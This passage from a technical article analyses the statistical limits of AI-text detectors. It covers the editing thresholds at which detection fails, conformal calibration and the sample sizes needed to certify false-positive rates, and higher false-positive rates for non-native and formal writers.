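| 2,000 | 0.0000002% | 0.003% |

At 300 tokens the test misses 45% of AI texts, and reducing that to 5% takes about 790 tokens. The miss rate also depends heavily on D. If D were 0.001, the test would miss 82% of AI texts at 1,000 tokens, the same rate the table gives for 100 tokens.

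The lemma also assumes stable sources, and its simplest form assumes independent tokens. Varshney and colleagues extend it to sources whose statistics stay constant and can be estimated from any one sufficiently long text. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2024) proves a related result for AI text without assuming constant statistics. As a model's text gets longer, its average surprise under that model approaches the average that the model's own probabilities predict. But this doesn't establish that human text behaves differently.

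For human authors, the stability assumption is harder to defend. A long essay reveals more about one student's habits but nothing about the range of habits among students. If that student happens to write much like the model, each extra page adds little evidence. (*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* derives limits for a varied student body.)

### How far apart models and writers are

Schnell sees no contradiction between the two 2023 papers. Sadasivan and colleagues describe what happens as the distributions get closer, while Chakraborty and colleagues describe how much more evidence a tester can get from any remaining difference. The papers seem to conflict partly because they apply TV to different units of text. If the TV between single sentences is 0.1, the TV between whole essays can be anywhere from 0.1 to nearly 1, depending on how the sentences differ and how strongly they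 depend on one another.

None of these theorems supplies the actual value of TV or D for a current model and a real group of students. Varshney and colleagues write D as a difference:

D = cross-entropy − entropy

The cross-entropy is the average surprise of human text under the model, which researchers can measure if they have the model's probabilities. The entropy is the surprise that would remain even with perfect knowledge of the human distribution, which nobody has. Varshney and colleagues conclude that a model with a lower cross-entropy is harder to detect, but this ranks models without giving a value for D.

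Measured error rates put a lower limit on TV, because the ceiling can be rearranged as TV ≥ TPR − FPR. In Liang and Li's test, Binoculars caught 91% of ChatGPT's text at a 1% FPR, so TV was at least about 0.90 for those texts, allowing for sampling error. Binoculars caught 45% of GPT-4o's peer reviews, which shows only that TV was at least about 0.44. We can't tell from that result whether human and AI reviews overlap a great deal or a better detector could separate them easily. Even a high detection rate applies only to the model, writers and text lengths in the test.

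### How much editing makes detection impossible

Li and colleagues study editing by letting an editor replace part of the model's output. They treat each author as a Markov source, whose next token depends only on a fixed number of preceding tokens. Under the null hypothesis, any member of a class of human writers may have written the text. Under the alternative, each token comes from the model with probability 1 − ε, and with probability ε from a distribution that the editor chooses, possibly based on all the earlier text.

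This editor can add to the share of any word but can't remove what remains of the model's contribution. If the model still uses a word more often than a human writer would, no choice of replacements can hide it. The amount of editing needed therefore depends on the word that the model overuses most:

D₀ = min over writers of [max over contexts and words of log(p₁/p₀)]

In other words, one finds the most overused word relative to each human writer, and then picks the writer for whom that overuse is smallest. Li and colleagues prove that detection changes character at a sharp boundary:

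- If D₀ ≤ −log(1 − ε), some choice of edits makes the AI text statistically identical to one human writer's. A test that flags each writer at most 1% of the time then catches at most 1% of the text edited in this way, however long it is.
- If D₀ > −log(1 − ε), there is a test whose error rates both approach zero as the text gets longer, for every writer in the class and every choice of edits.

For example, suppose a language has two words and context doesn't matter. The model uses the words 80% and 20% of the time, and the only human writer uses them 40% and 60% of the time. The model uses the first word twice as often as the human, so D₀ = log 2 and the boundary is at ε = ½. If an editor replaces a quarter of the tokens, the first word still makes up at least 60% of the text, above the human's 40%. If the editor replaces half, the model's remaining output contributes 40% and 10% of the text,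 and replacing the rest with the second word gives exactly the human's 40% and 60%.

"Impossible" here refers to the worst case, in which the editor knows both distributions and chooses replacements to match. If a student rewrites half of an AI essay, some detector may still recognise the result.

The boundary can also greatly overstate how much editing is needed, because the editor in this model replaces tokens without regard to what they were. Someone who reads the finished text can change only words the model overuses. In the two-word language, that person would turn half of the first words into second words, altering 40% of the tokens instead of 50%. Suppose instead that the model uses the first word 1% of the time and the human 0.01%. The formula requires replacing 99% of the tokens, but someone who reads the text needs to change less than 1%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that edits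 to finished text need not follow their model.

Even where the theorem shows that reliable detection is possible, it doesn't give the length of text needed, which Li and colleagues list as unresolved. D₀ can also shrink, but not grow, as the class of human writers expands. If the class includes someone who writes exactly like the model, D₀ is zero and detection is impossible even if the model's text is unedited.

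### Clipping

The proof suggests clipping token scores in existing detectors, which limits how much any one token can contribute. Many detectors average a score over tokens, so a few unusual words can outweigh everything else. Suppose a person inserts one word into a 200-token AI text, and the model ranked that word 20,000th among its candidates. That word alone adds 100 to the average rank, easily enough to make the text look human. Capping each token's rank at 20 reduces the word's contribution to 0.1.

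Clipping limits how much surprising words count, even though they can be real evidence of a human author. In Li and colleagues' analysis, clipping improves the guaranteed separation when the share of replaced tokens exceeds the share of human tokens that the cap affects.

They tested clipping on the same AI passages, each up to about 220 tokens long, that they had used to compare the scores. They replaced randomly located parts of these passages with human text and set separate thresholds for the original and clipped scores. The table gives average detection rates at a target FPR of 5%.

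| Score | Unedited AI text, original → clipped | 20% replaced, original → clipped |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 62.6% → 59.7% | 9.2% → 16.8% |
| Rank | 70.7% → 65.4% | 0.1% → 21.5% |
| Surprise minus expected surprise | 91.6% → 87.5% | 61.5% → 84.6% |
| Binoculars | 92.0% → 92.5% | 58.8% → 85.7% |

At a target FPR of 1%, clipping raised Binoculars' detection rate by 24 to 43 percentage points across nine combinations of text collection and model. It raised the likelihood score's detection rate by at most 7 points. These gains are averages over replacement rates from 0 to 50%. Some of Binoculars' gain came from a higher actual FPR, which rose from 0.9% to 1.2% on average and reached 2.0% in one combination.

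The gains for Binoculars were much smaller on RAID, a benchmark with eleven kinds of alteration, such as misspellings and paraphrasing. At a target FPR of 5%, clipping added less than one point at every level of editing up to half the tokens. It added nothing against paraphrasing, presumably because a paraphrase doesn't depend on a few extreme words. Its largest gain was 6 points against synonym replacement, with a version that Li and colleagues had tuned specifically for that alteration. An instructor with a single essay wouldn't know which alteration to expect. That version also caught 9 points less of the unedited AI text, and its actual FPR rose from 4.6% to 5.6%.

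## How many human texts it takes to certify a 1% rate

A published false-positive rate (FPR) is an estimate, because testers can score only a limited number of human texts. In the invented table of 1,000 human essays, a threshold of 90 flagged ten, for an FPR of 1%. Another 1,000 essays from the same population could easily have produced six flags or fifteen. At such a strict threshold, the estimate depends on the few human essays that look most like AI writing.

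### Setting a threshold from ranked scores

Suppose the instructor has 99 essays that earlier students wrote without AI. The instructor scores all of them, then compares the new essay's 93 with the results. The conformal p-value turns this comparison into a number:

p = (1 + number of human scores at least as high as the new score) / (n + 1)

Here n, the number of calibration essays, is 99, so n + 1 is 100. If none of the calibration essays scored 93 or more, p is 1/100, or 1%. If two of them did, p is 3%. A test with a 1% FPR flags the essay when p is at most 1%, which happens here only if the essay scores higher than all 99 calibration essays.

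*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that this works. If the student wrote the essay unaided, it and the 99 others are 100 human essays from the same source. Each is equally likely to have the highest score, so the student's essay will have it one time in 100. The proof doesn't assume that scores follow a bell curve or that words are independent, and it holds for any score, even one that catches no AI text.

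With n human texts, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a 1% threshold needs at least 99 texts, a 0.1% threshold needs 999, and a 0.01% threshold needs 9,999. With only 50 texts, even an essay that outscores all of them gets a p-value of about 2%, so the test can never flag anything at 1%.

### One per cent on average

The guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets the instructor might have collected. But the instructor has only one set, and its threshold may be too low or too high. If the 99 earlier students happened to write much less like AI than most students do, their top score will be low, and the detector will flag too many honest students for as long as the instructor uses that threshold.

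Suppose the threshold is the highest score among 99 human texts. The true FPR exceeds f only if none of the 99 texts scores in the top fraction f of all human texts, which has probability (1 − f)⁹⁹. That probability is 37% for f = 1% and 5% for f = 3%. So the true FPR could plausibly be 3%, even though it averages 1% across calibration sets.

Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, ran a simulation with 200 calibration sets of each size and a target FPR of 1%. With 100 texts per set, the average FPR was 0.93%, but the middle 95% of results ran from 0.02% to 3.71%. Halving the width of that range takes about four times as many texts. The range was 0.52% to 1.78% with 1,000 texts and 0.64% to 1.37% with 2,000.

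### At most one per cent, with 95% confidence

An institution may want to be 95% confident that the threshold it uses has an FPR below 1%, rather than only knowing that the FPR is below 1% on average. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, show that the usual method falls well short of 95% confidence. They simulated 1,000 data sets and, for each, chose the lowest threshold that flagged at most 5% of the null examples. Only about half of these thresholds had a true FPR below 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the error over several splits of the data, did no better.

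Their remedy is to choose a stricter rank. Sort the n human scores from lowest to highest and consider flagging everything above the k-th. This threshold is too low if at least k of the n scores fall below the point that cuts off the top α of all human text. Each score does so with probability 1 − α, so the chance of a bad threshold is at most

v(k) = Σⱼ₌ₖⁿ C(n, j) (1 − α)ʲ αⁿ⁻ʲ

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j texts from n. The rule takes the smallest k for which v(k) is at most δ, the risk that the institution will accept. The strictest choice is the highest score, k = n, for which v is (1 − α)ⁿ. That has to be at most δ, so

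n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

For an FPR of 1% and 95% confidence, this gives 299 texts. For an FPR of 5%, 59 are enough.

The next table compares this rule with the conformal one at a target of 1%. Under both rules, the detector flags texts that score above the calibration score shown.

| Human texts | Threshold for 1% on average | Chance that its true FPR exceeds 1% | Threshold for 95% confidence | Average FPR of that threshold |
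|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | highest score | 37% | none possible | – |
| 299 | 3rd highest | 42% | highest score | 0.33% |
| 1,000 | 10th highest | 46% | 5th highest | 0.50% |
| 10,000 | 100th highest | 49% | 84th highest | 0.84% |

More texts don't make the average rule less likely to exceed 1%. They make it exceed 1% by less.

To be fairly sure of keeping the false-positive rate (FPR) under 1%, a tester has to aim for a lower rate, which means catching less AI text. A tester with 299 human texts has to aim for about 0.33%, while one with 10,000 can aim for about 0.84%. If human and AI scores follow bell curves three standard deviations apart, a detector catches 75% of AI text at an FPR of 1%, about 73% at 0.84%, and only about 61% at 0.33%.

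For Liang and Li's threshold, with 1,000 texts and a 1% target, the exact binomial formula also gives a tighter upper limit than their general bound, about 1.7% instead of 5.4%. Their bound is looser because it covers every possible threshold at once, including those in the middle of the distribution, where estimates vary most.

### Checking a finished detector

Someone who buys a detector with a fixed threshold can estimate an upper bound on its false-positive rate (FPR) by running it on N new human texts and counting the flags, K. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound is the FPR at which K or fewer flags would have a 5% probability. The bound excludes higher rates because they would make such a low count even less likely. Over many such audits, at most 5% would give a bound below the true rate.

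With no flags at all, the bound U solves (1 − U)ᴺ = 0.05, so

U = 1 − 0.05^(1/N), or roughly 3/N

A detector that flags none of 100 human texts could still have an FPR of 3%. Epoch AI found that two commercial detectors each flagged none of 495 human texts, which gives an upper bound of 0.6% on each detector's FPR if the texts are independent.

The table shows how many independent texts an auditor needs to put the bound at or below a given rate.

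| FPR to certify | Texts needed with no flags | Texts needed with one flag |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

The minimum is again 299 human texts. If all of them fall below a threshold, one can be 95% confident that at most 1% of human texts lie above it.

Mandap and colleagues point out that the auditor must fix N before seeing any results. Otherwise, a vendor could keep testing until the running count looked good, and the published bound would be too low. For the same reason, if a tester sets a threshold to flag 1% of a set of texts, it will flag 1% of those texts whatever its true FPR is. To estimate the true FPR, the tester must use fresh texts or a calculation that accounts for how the threshold was chosen, as Tong and colleagues' does.

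Confirming a false-positive rate of 0.01%, or one in 10,000, takes far more human text than many benchmarks contain. Hans and colleagues reported that Binoculars catches over 90% of AI text at that rate. To confirm the rate from scratch, an auditor would need about 30,000 independent human texts, none of them flagged. The Mozilla Foundation evaluated Binoculars using a collection with 990,000 human texts, which is easily large enough if the texts are independent and resemble those being judged.

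Researchers can still report a detection rate at a 0.01% FPR from a smaller test set. Liang and Li do so with test sets of 1,000 human texts, where one false positive is an FPR of 0.1%. They interpolate linearly between the detection rates at 0% and 0.1%. Because 0.01% is only a tenth of the way along that line, the result is close to the detection rate they would get by using the highest human score as the threshold. But a threshold set at the highest of 1,000 human scores has a true FPR of about 0.1% on average, ten times the reported rate.

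Liang and Li tested the interpolation on a larger collection with 21,686 human texts, where it changed the detection rate by at most 0.09 percentage points. Drawing a line between neighbouring points therefore does little harm when the points are close together, but this test doesn't establish the true FPR. Even in the larger collection, only two human texts score above the threshold for a 0.01% FPR, so the 95% upper bound on the true FPR at that threshold is about 0.03%.

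### Several texts from the same author

Epoch AI's 495 passages came from 99 authors, five from each. If a detector misclassifies one of an author's passages as AI, it may well misclassify the others too, because they share a style. Epoch AI acknowledges that the passages are not fully independent.

In the extreme case, a detector flags either all of an author's passages or none of them. The study then contains 99 independent observations, not 495, and the upper bound rises from 0.6% to 3%. Real authors presumably fall somewhere in between. Survey statisticians often use an approximate effective sample size for such data:

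N_eff = N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the number of texts per author and ρ is the correlation between errors on texts by the same author. If ρ is 0.25, the 495 passages are equivalent to about 248 independent ones, and the bound is 1.2%. A test with no flags can't be used to estimate ρ, because it has no errors to check for clustering.

Clustering also makes the conformal p-value unreliable. Suppose the instructor calibrates on 100 essays, five from each of 20 students, and each student's essays all get the same score. A new honest student has a 1 in 21 chance of outscoring all the others, so the test's average FPR is 4.8% instead of the nominal 1%. An instructor with access to many students should therefore collect one essay from each of 299 students rather than five from each of 60. The second plan yields 300 essays, but if the detector flags either all of a student's essays or none, zero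 false positives would support an upper bound of only 4.9%.

### A threshold for each category

Human scores vary with the kind of text, so the AdaDetectGPT group uses a separate null distribution for each category. For *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected more than 370,000 human texts from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The texts fall into eight categories: academia, finance, government, general knowledge, legislation, medicine, news and user reviews. A user pastes in a text and picks its category, and the detector ranks the text's score among the human scores for that category.

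If the user doesn't know the category, the detector calculates all eight p-values and reports the largest, so it flags a text at 1% only if the text would be flagged in every category. The 1% guarantee still holds for any text that belongs to one of the eight, because the largest p-value can't be smaller than the one for the right category. But AI text becomes harder to detect, since it has to meet the strictest of the eight thresholds. A student essay may not belong to any of the eight, and then the guarantee doesn't cover it.

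Zhou and colleagues prove that their test controls the FPR as the number of human texts grows without limit. Their p-value is essentially the conformal one, so the ranking argument also guarantees control on average for finite samples, as long as the detector was not trained on the calibration texts. A classifier tends to give lower scores to human texts it was trained on than to new ones, so calibrating on them would set the threshold too low.

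The measured FPRs at a target of 1% were zero for academia, finance and user reviews, 0.7% for general knowledge, 1.3% for government, legislation and medicine, and 2.7% for news. These are all rounded multiples of 1/150, which suggests that each category had 150 human texts. If so, news had four flags, which is not strong evidence of a problem: with eight categories and a true FPR of 1% in each, at least one category would have four or more flags about 40% of the time. However, 150 texts are too few to certify a 1% rate, because the upper bound on the true FPR is 2% even for the categories with no flags, and 6% for news. Pooling all eight categories gives about 11 flags in 1,200 texts, which is close to the target, but an institution can learn little from it about any one category.

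Certifying eight categories separately, with 299 texts each, would take 2,392 texts. Each threshold would have a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one is too low could be as high as 40%. To be 95% confident in all eight at once, an institution could divide the 5% risk among them, which raises the requirement to 505 texts per category, or 4,040 in total. For web text, *NormDetect* (Cui, Meng and Tang, 2026) needs fewer texts because it sets one threshold on 3,000 human texts and then checks a Clopper–Pearson bound for each category.

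### A threshold for each length

Length changes the null distribution too. Many scores are averages over tokens, and an average over a few tokens varies more than an average over many. Janga and Zhan derive the effect for a score whose average on human text doesn't depend on length. If a threshold has an FPR of α at n₀ tokens, its FPR at n tokens is

1 − Φ(z √(n/n₀))

where z is the point on the standard bell curve that has a fraction α above it. A threshold with an FPR of 1% at 200 tokens would have an FPR of 5% at 100 tokens and 12% at 50.

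A detector's FPR can rise or fall when texts are shorter than those used to set its threshold. Janga and Zhan set thresholds for a 5% FPR on human texts of 200 tokens, then applied them to texts of ten tokens. Binoculars' FPR rose to 29%. The likelihood score's FPR fell to 1%, because the opening tokens of a text are hard to predict, which makes short texts look human. It also caught very little of the short AI text.

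The conformal remedy is to sort the calibration texts into bands by length and rank each new text only against its own band. Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Bounding False Positives*, tested this on several collections, with 5,000 human calibration texts from each. On the MAGE collection, the detector Binoculars caught 50% of AI text at a 1% target FPR with a single conformal threshold and 76% with one for each length band. On RealDet, the gain was smaller, from 81% to 86%. A single threshold has to be high enough for the lengths that produce the highest human scores, which makes it needlessly strict for other lengths.

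Zhu and colleagues rely on a theorem that limits the fraction of future human texts a detector will misclassify, but only on average over calibration sets. They describe their guarantee more strongly, as a limit on the fraction itself. In Janga and Zhan's tests, which used 300 random splits of their data and a target FPR of 5%, length-specific thresholds had an average FPR between 4.9% and 5.0% for every detector and length, but the FPRs of individual thresholds mostly fell between about 3% and 7%.

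The length bands must also be narrow, because the FPR can vary widely within a band. When Janga and Zhan put all texts from 10 to 100 tokens in one band, Binoculars had an FPR of 10.6% on the shortest texts and 1.4% on the longest. But narrower bands contain fewer texts, and a band with fewer than 99 can't support a 1% threshold. One of their sources, a news collection, had only 102 articles of 200 tokens or more. Splitting by category as well makes the shortage worse. With eight categories and five length bands in each, it would take nearly 12,000 human texts to put 299 in every cell.

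The tester has to fix the length bands beforehand. Comparing each new text with the calibration texts nearest to it in length would save data, but Janga and Zhan warn that this loses the formal guarantee, because the new text then determines which texts it is compared with. They also suggest that a detector return "not enough text" for any length at which it catches too little AI text to be useful. This keeps the guarantee, since the decision depends on the text's length and not on its score. With a minimum detection rate of 80%, their three detectors would have returned no verdict at any length up to 200 tokens, even at a 5% FPR.

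### What the guarantees assume

Every conformal guarantee here assumes that an honest new text is exchangeable with the calibration texts. This means that reordering the texts wouldn't change the probabilities, so the new text is no more likely than the others to score high. Tong and colleagues' rule and the Clopper–Pearson bound need the stronger assumption that all the texts are independent draws from one distribution. If each category or length has its own threshold, the assumption has to hold within each group, and the guarantee doesn't extend to subgroups. At 50 tokens, Janga and Zhan's pooled threshold for the likelihood score had an overall FPR near its 5% target but flagged 13.2% of human Wikipedia passages and 0.8% of news passages.

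Mandap and colleagues bound the damage when the assumption fails. If the total variation distance between the calibration population and the population being tested is TV, and the new text is independent of the calibration set, the average FPR is at most

α + TV

A distance of 0.02, which would be very hard to notice, could thus triple a 1% rate. The bound is also difficult to use, because TV is unknown and a small sample of new texts can't show that it is small. (Differences between groups of writers and changes over time are the usual reasons for a large TV.)

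Even if the students don't change, an instructor can break the assumption by running the detector only on essays that already read like ChatGPT. The honest essays in that group are not a random sample of honest essays, and they probably score higher than the calibration essays. The detector may flag well over 1% of them, although the same threshold would flag 1% of the honest essays in the whole class. To calibrate for this use, the instructor would need human essays that had raised the same suspicion.

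AI text mistakenly included in the calibration set does less harm to honest students because it tends to raise the threshold, which lowers the FPR but lets more AI essays through. With only 99 calibration texts, one undetected AI essay could set the threshold by itself and leave the detector nearly useless.

The p-value is also valid only if the instructor runs one test per essay. An instructor who tries three detectors on four excerpt lengths has twelve chances to find a high score. Mandap and colleagues show that dividing the 1% equally among the twelve tests keeps the overall FPR at 1% on average. But each test then has to reach a p-value of 1/1,200, which requires at least 1,199 human texts.

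## When human writing is not one distribution

The calibration rules in the previous section keep the false-positive rate (FPR) near 1% for human texts from one population. But an accusation concerns one writer, whose style the instructor usually doesn't know. Some people may write much more like a language model than others, so the accused student's rate can be far from the rate for the whole class.

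### The composite null

Let θ stand for everything about a student that affects their writing, such as ability, first language and habits, and let p_θ be the distribution of that student's unaided essays. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* writes the null hypothesis as a claim that some student with an unknown θ wrote the document. Statisticians call a null hypothesis composite when it covers a family of distributions instead of a single one. A detector's FPR for one student is then

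α(θ) = Pr(the detector flags the essay | student θ wrote it)

Published false-positive rates usually average α(θ) over writers, but in classical testing theory the size of a test is the highest value of α(θ). A test of size 1% flags each honest writer at most 1% of the time.

A detector's average false-positive rate (FPR) can differ greatly from its size, the highest FPR for any group of writers. Suppose a detector never flags 95% of writers but flags the other 5% on a fifth of their honest essays. Its average FPR is 1%, but its size is 20%. If errors are independent between essays, a student in that 5% who submits ten honest essays has an 89% chance of being flagged at least once. If every student had a 1% FPR, that chance would be just under 10%.

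One essay each from many people is enough to estimate a detector's average false-positive rate, but not how much that rate varies between writers. If one writer in 1,000 had a false-positive rate of 90%, that person would add only 0.09 percentage points to the average. To show with 95% confidence that the rate for one particular student is below 1%, a tester would need at least 299 unaided essays by that student.

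### Protecting the writer most like a model

An example shows how limiting the FPR for every writer reduces detection. Suppose that scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and are centred on 0 for 95% of writers, 2 for the other 5%, and 4 for AI text. The tester doesn't know which group a writer belongs to.

| Rule | Threshold | FPR, majority | FPR, minority | AI text caught |
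|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% on average | 2.95 | 0.16% | 17% | 85% |
| At most 1% for every writer | 4.33 | 0.0008% | 1% | 37% |

No test based on these scores can catch more than 37% of AI text while keeping every writer's FPR at or below 1%. Any such test must meet that limit for the minority writers, and by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test that meets it for them alone catches 37%. The minority's distribution is the least favourable one. A test that is optimal against it, and that flags no other writers more often, is optimal for the whole composite null.

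The least favourable distribution is sometimes a mixture of writers. Suppose a model writes in ten styles equally often, and each of ten students always writes in a different one of those styles. Each student's writing is at a total variation distance of 0.9 from the model's. But the students' pooled writing has the same distribution as the model's, so any detector's true-positive rate (TPR) equals the average of the students' FPRs. A detector that flags each student at most 1% of the time can therefore catch at most 1% of AI text. An instructor who knew each student's style could instead flag every essay that wasn't in the student's own style, which would catch 90% of AI essays without flagging any honest ones.

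In 1965 the statistician Peter Huber extended the idea to cases where the tester knows each distribution only approximately. He allowed each hypothesis to include every distribution close to a given one, then found the two distributions, one from each hypothesis, that are hardest to tell apart. The likelihood-ratio test for that pair has the best worst-case performance. It limits the influence of any single observation, much as Li and colleagues' clipping does for tokens.

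Limiting the FPR for each recognised group is easier than limiting it for each writer. *A Fairness-Promoting Detection Objective With Applications in AI-Assisted Test Security* (Fauss and Choi, 2025) derives the optimal detector when the FPR must stay below a limit in every group. If the tester in the bell-curve example knew each student's group, they could use a threshold of 2.33 for the majority and 4.33 for the minority. Both groups would then have an FPR of 1%, but a majority student who handed in AI text would have a 95% chance of detection, compared with 37% for a minority student. Each group's FPR would also be an average over its members, so some students could still have an FPR above 1%.

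### Three bounds on false accusations

*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* applies the inequality TPR ≤ FPR + TV to one student at a time. A student whose writing is at distance TV from AI text must have an FPR of at least TPR − TV. Three results follow:

- **Average case.** If a fraction π of students write within a distance δ of AI text, the average FPR is at least π × (TPR − δ). With 10% of students within 0.05 and a TPR of 80%, that is 7.5%. If 10,000 students each submitted one honest essay, the detector would flag about 750.
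- **Worst case.** If no student's FPR may exceed α₀, the TPR is at most α₀ + δ*, where δ* is the distance from AI text to the nearest student. With a limit of 1% and a nearest student at 0.05, the detector can catch at most 6% of AI text.
- **Groups.** A group's average FPR is at least the TPR minus the distance between AI text and the group's pooled writing. If that distance is 0.4, a detector with a TPR of 80% must flag at least 40% of the group's honest essays.

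The worst-case bound on TPR can be far above the true maximum. In the ten-style example, the bound is 91% and the true maximum is 1%. The paper acknowledges that its result is weaker than a theorem like Huber's, which would also identify the best test.

The paper describes the numbers in its examples as illustrative, since nobody has measured π or δ, but argues that they are plausible. International students make up 20–33% of enrolment at some institutions, and early detectors flagged most of one set of essays by non-native speakers. But a high FPR doesn't establish overlap, because a detector that flags everything has an FPR of 100% even for people who write nothing like a model.

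Sadasivan and colleagues estimated a distance of about 0.2 to 0.4 between AI text and human writing as a whole. This estimate doesn't support the paper's other argument, that individual distances below 0.1 are plausible for some students. As the paper's own appendix shows, pooling writers can make their distance from AI text smaller than their average individual distance, but never larger. In the ten-style example, the pooled distance is zero and every individual distance is 0.9.

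The same inequality turns measured error rates into limits on overlap:

π ≤ average FPR / (TPR − δ)

In the *Steer-to-Detect* tests, Binoculars caught 91% of ChatGPT's text at a 1% FPR. If those rates are accurate, at most 1.2% of the human writers in that test were within 0.05 of ChatGPT, so the 10% in the example can't apply to them. A high TPR and a low average FPR therefore show that few writers in the tested population overlap closely with the tested AI text, though some still may, and the result might differ in another population.

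An institution would struggle to estimate these distances for its own students, because a detector's error rates give only a lower limit on them. The paper recommends measuring FPRs directly on verified human texts from each group and type of assignment, and reporting them alongside the TPR for the same type of assignment.

### Non-native writers

Most research on group differences concerns people writing in a second language. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones. Eighteen of the TOEFL essays were flagged by all seven detectors, and all but two were flagged by at least one.

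Liang and colleagues then had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, which cut the average FPR to 12%. When ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, their average FPR rose to 57%. These results support the researchers' explanation that the detectors were flagging essays for plain, predictable wording.

The study is now mainly of historical interest. Most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, and Liang and colleagues did not set them all to the same FPR. The writers differed in age, country and task as well as first language, and the TOEFL essays all came from one Chinese educational forum. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a systematic review focused on medical students, reports a similar gap across six experimental studies, with median FPRs of 55.7% for non-native speakers and 3.2% for native speakers. An instructor can't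 use a median over several studies to predict how a particular detector would perform at a carefully set threshold.

Yang Jiang and colleagues at ETS, however, built detectors for essays from the GRE, a graduate admissions test that ETS runs. They reported accuracy close to 100% and found no evidence that the detectors disadvantaged non-native writers. Schnell points out that the two studies need not conflict, because Jiang and colleagues developed and tested their detectors on the same kind of essay. In terms of the likelihood ratio, their human text came from roughly the right population. Their result also suggests that non-native writing need not overlap much with ChatGPT's, even though the 2023 detectors confused the two.

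Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, explains why error rates are easier to measure on such tests. The prompts and time limit are fixed, supervisors watch the writers, and the testing organisation has a large supply of genuine answers. An instructor who sets a new take-home essay every term has none of these advantages. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* predicts that tightly constrained tasks make human and AI answers more alike and so harder to separate. The GRE result fits poorly with that prediction. Constraints may have this effect, but evidently not always enough to defeat a detector built for the task.

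*Who Writes What* (Li and Wan, 2025) used essays from a larger sample of 2,569 people, nearly all Asian learners of English. English proficiency and language environment affected the accuracy of nearly every detector tested. But Li and Wan also had 12 models write essays imitating each person, so 12 of every 13 texts were AI-written. Overall accuracy in such a collection depends mostly on how much AI text a detector misses, so it is little help in estimating how often human writers would be falsely accused.

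The largest collection comes from a company that edits academic English. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 openly available detectors on 104,752 documents that non-native speakers wrote between 2018 and 2022. The detectors' false-positive rates ranged from 0.0% for Binoculars to 100.0% for a score based on token ranks; Fast-DetectGPT's was about 25%.

This wide range is better evidence about thresholds than about non-native writing. Park and colleagues converted each score to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged everything above 0.5. If the conversion puts ordinary human text above 0.5, the detector flags everyone. The conversion they list for Binoculars gives higher AI scores to higher ratios, although the original method treats low ratios as signs of AI, so the 0.0% is meaningful only if they inverted the ratio first. They tested no AI text, so a detector with a low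 FPR might also fail to detect any AI text. They also had no manuscripts by native speakers, so the study can't show whether non-native writers fared worse.

Their comparison of each document with its professionally edited version is more informative because the author and content stayed the same. Editing by a native speaker raised Fast-DetectGPT's false-positive rate from 25% to 32% but lowered that of MAGE, a trained classifier, from 17% to 8%. More polished English can therefore make a false positive more likely with one detector and less likely with another.

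### Formal writers

Detectors can also have high false-positive rates on writing by fluent native speakers. In *Amplifying, Not Learning*, Smirnov (2026) set thresholds that flagged 1% of the human answers in HC3, a collection of human and ChatGPT answers to questions. At those thresholds, one detector flagged 40% of formal essays by native-speaking students, and another, publicly available detector flagged 56%.

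According to Smirnov, this happens because these detectors largely measure how predictable a text is, so they share the weakness of scores that use only the numerator of the likelihood ratio. When Smirnov compared formal with informal human texts, the formal text scored as more AI-like in 91% of pairs under log-rank, but in only 33% under Fast-DetectGPT and 45% under Binoculars, which both use a baseline. Fast-DetectGPT may therefore put informal writers at more risk than formal ones.

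Smirnov also corrected the grammar of essays by non-native speakers, which raised their AI scores by 0.15 to 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. This fits with Liang and colleagues' results if predictability raises AI scores, because correcting errors makes a text more predictable, while enriching its vocabulary makes it less so.

Smirnov argues that detectors can't avoid this problem without losing the ability to recognise text from unfamiliar models. To catch 90% of text from new models, one detector had to flag 69% of formal human writing from unfamiliar collections. None of the 56 publicly available detectors in the main comparison combined a low FPR for formal writers with good detection of text from new models. This is strong evidence about those detectors, but results for commercial products on admissions essays suggest that the problem isn't universal.

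### Admissions essays from before ChatGPT

*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) examines 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. Each applicant wrote at least five essays of about 250 to 500 words. ChatGPT came out one day before the 2022 deadline, so Isley and colleagues treat every flag from 2020 to 2022 as a false positive.

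Two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, labelled each essay "AI", "mixed" or "human". For each of four flagging rules, the table shows the share of applicants with at least one false positive and the false-positive rate per essay.

| Rule | Essays flagged in 2020, 2021, 2022 | Applicants flagged in 2020, 2021, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero "AI" with high confidence | 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.3% | 0.7%, 0.5%, 1.4% |
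| Pangram "AI" | 0.0%, 0.1%, 0.1% | 0.2%, 0.4%, 0.5% |
| GPTZero "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.4%, 1.0%, 1.6% | 6.4%, 4.7%, 6.8% |
| Pangram "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4%, 1.6%, 2.8% | 6.3%, 7.2%, 11.9% |

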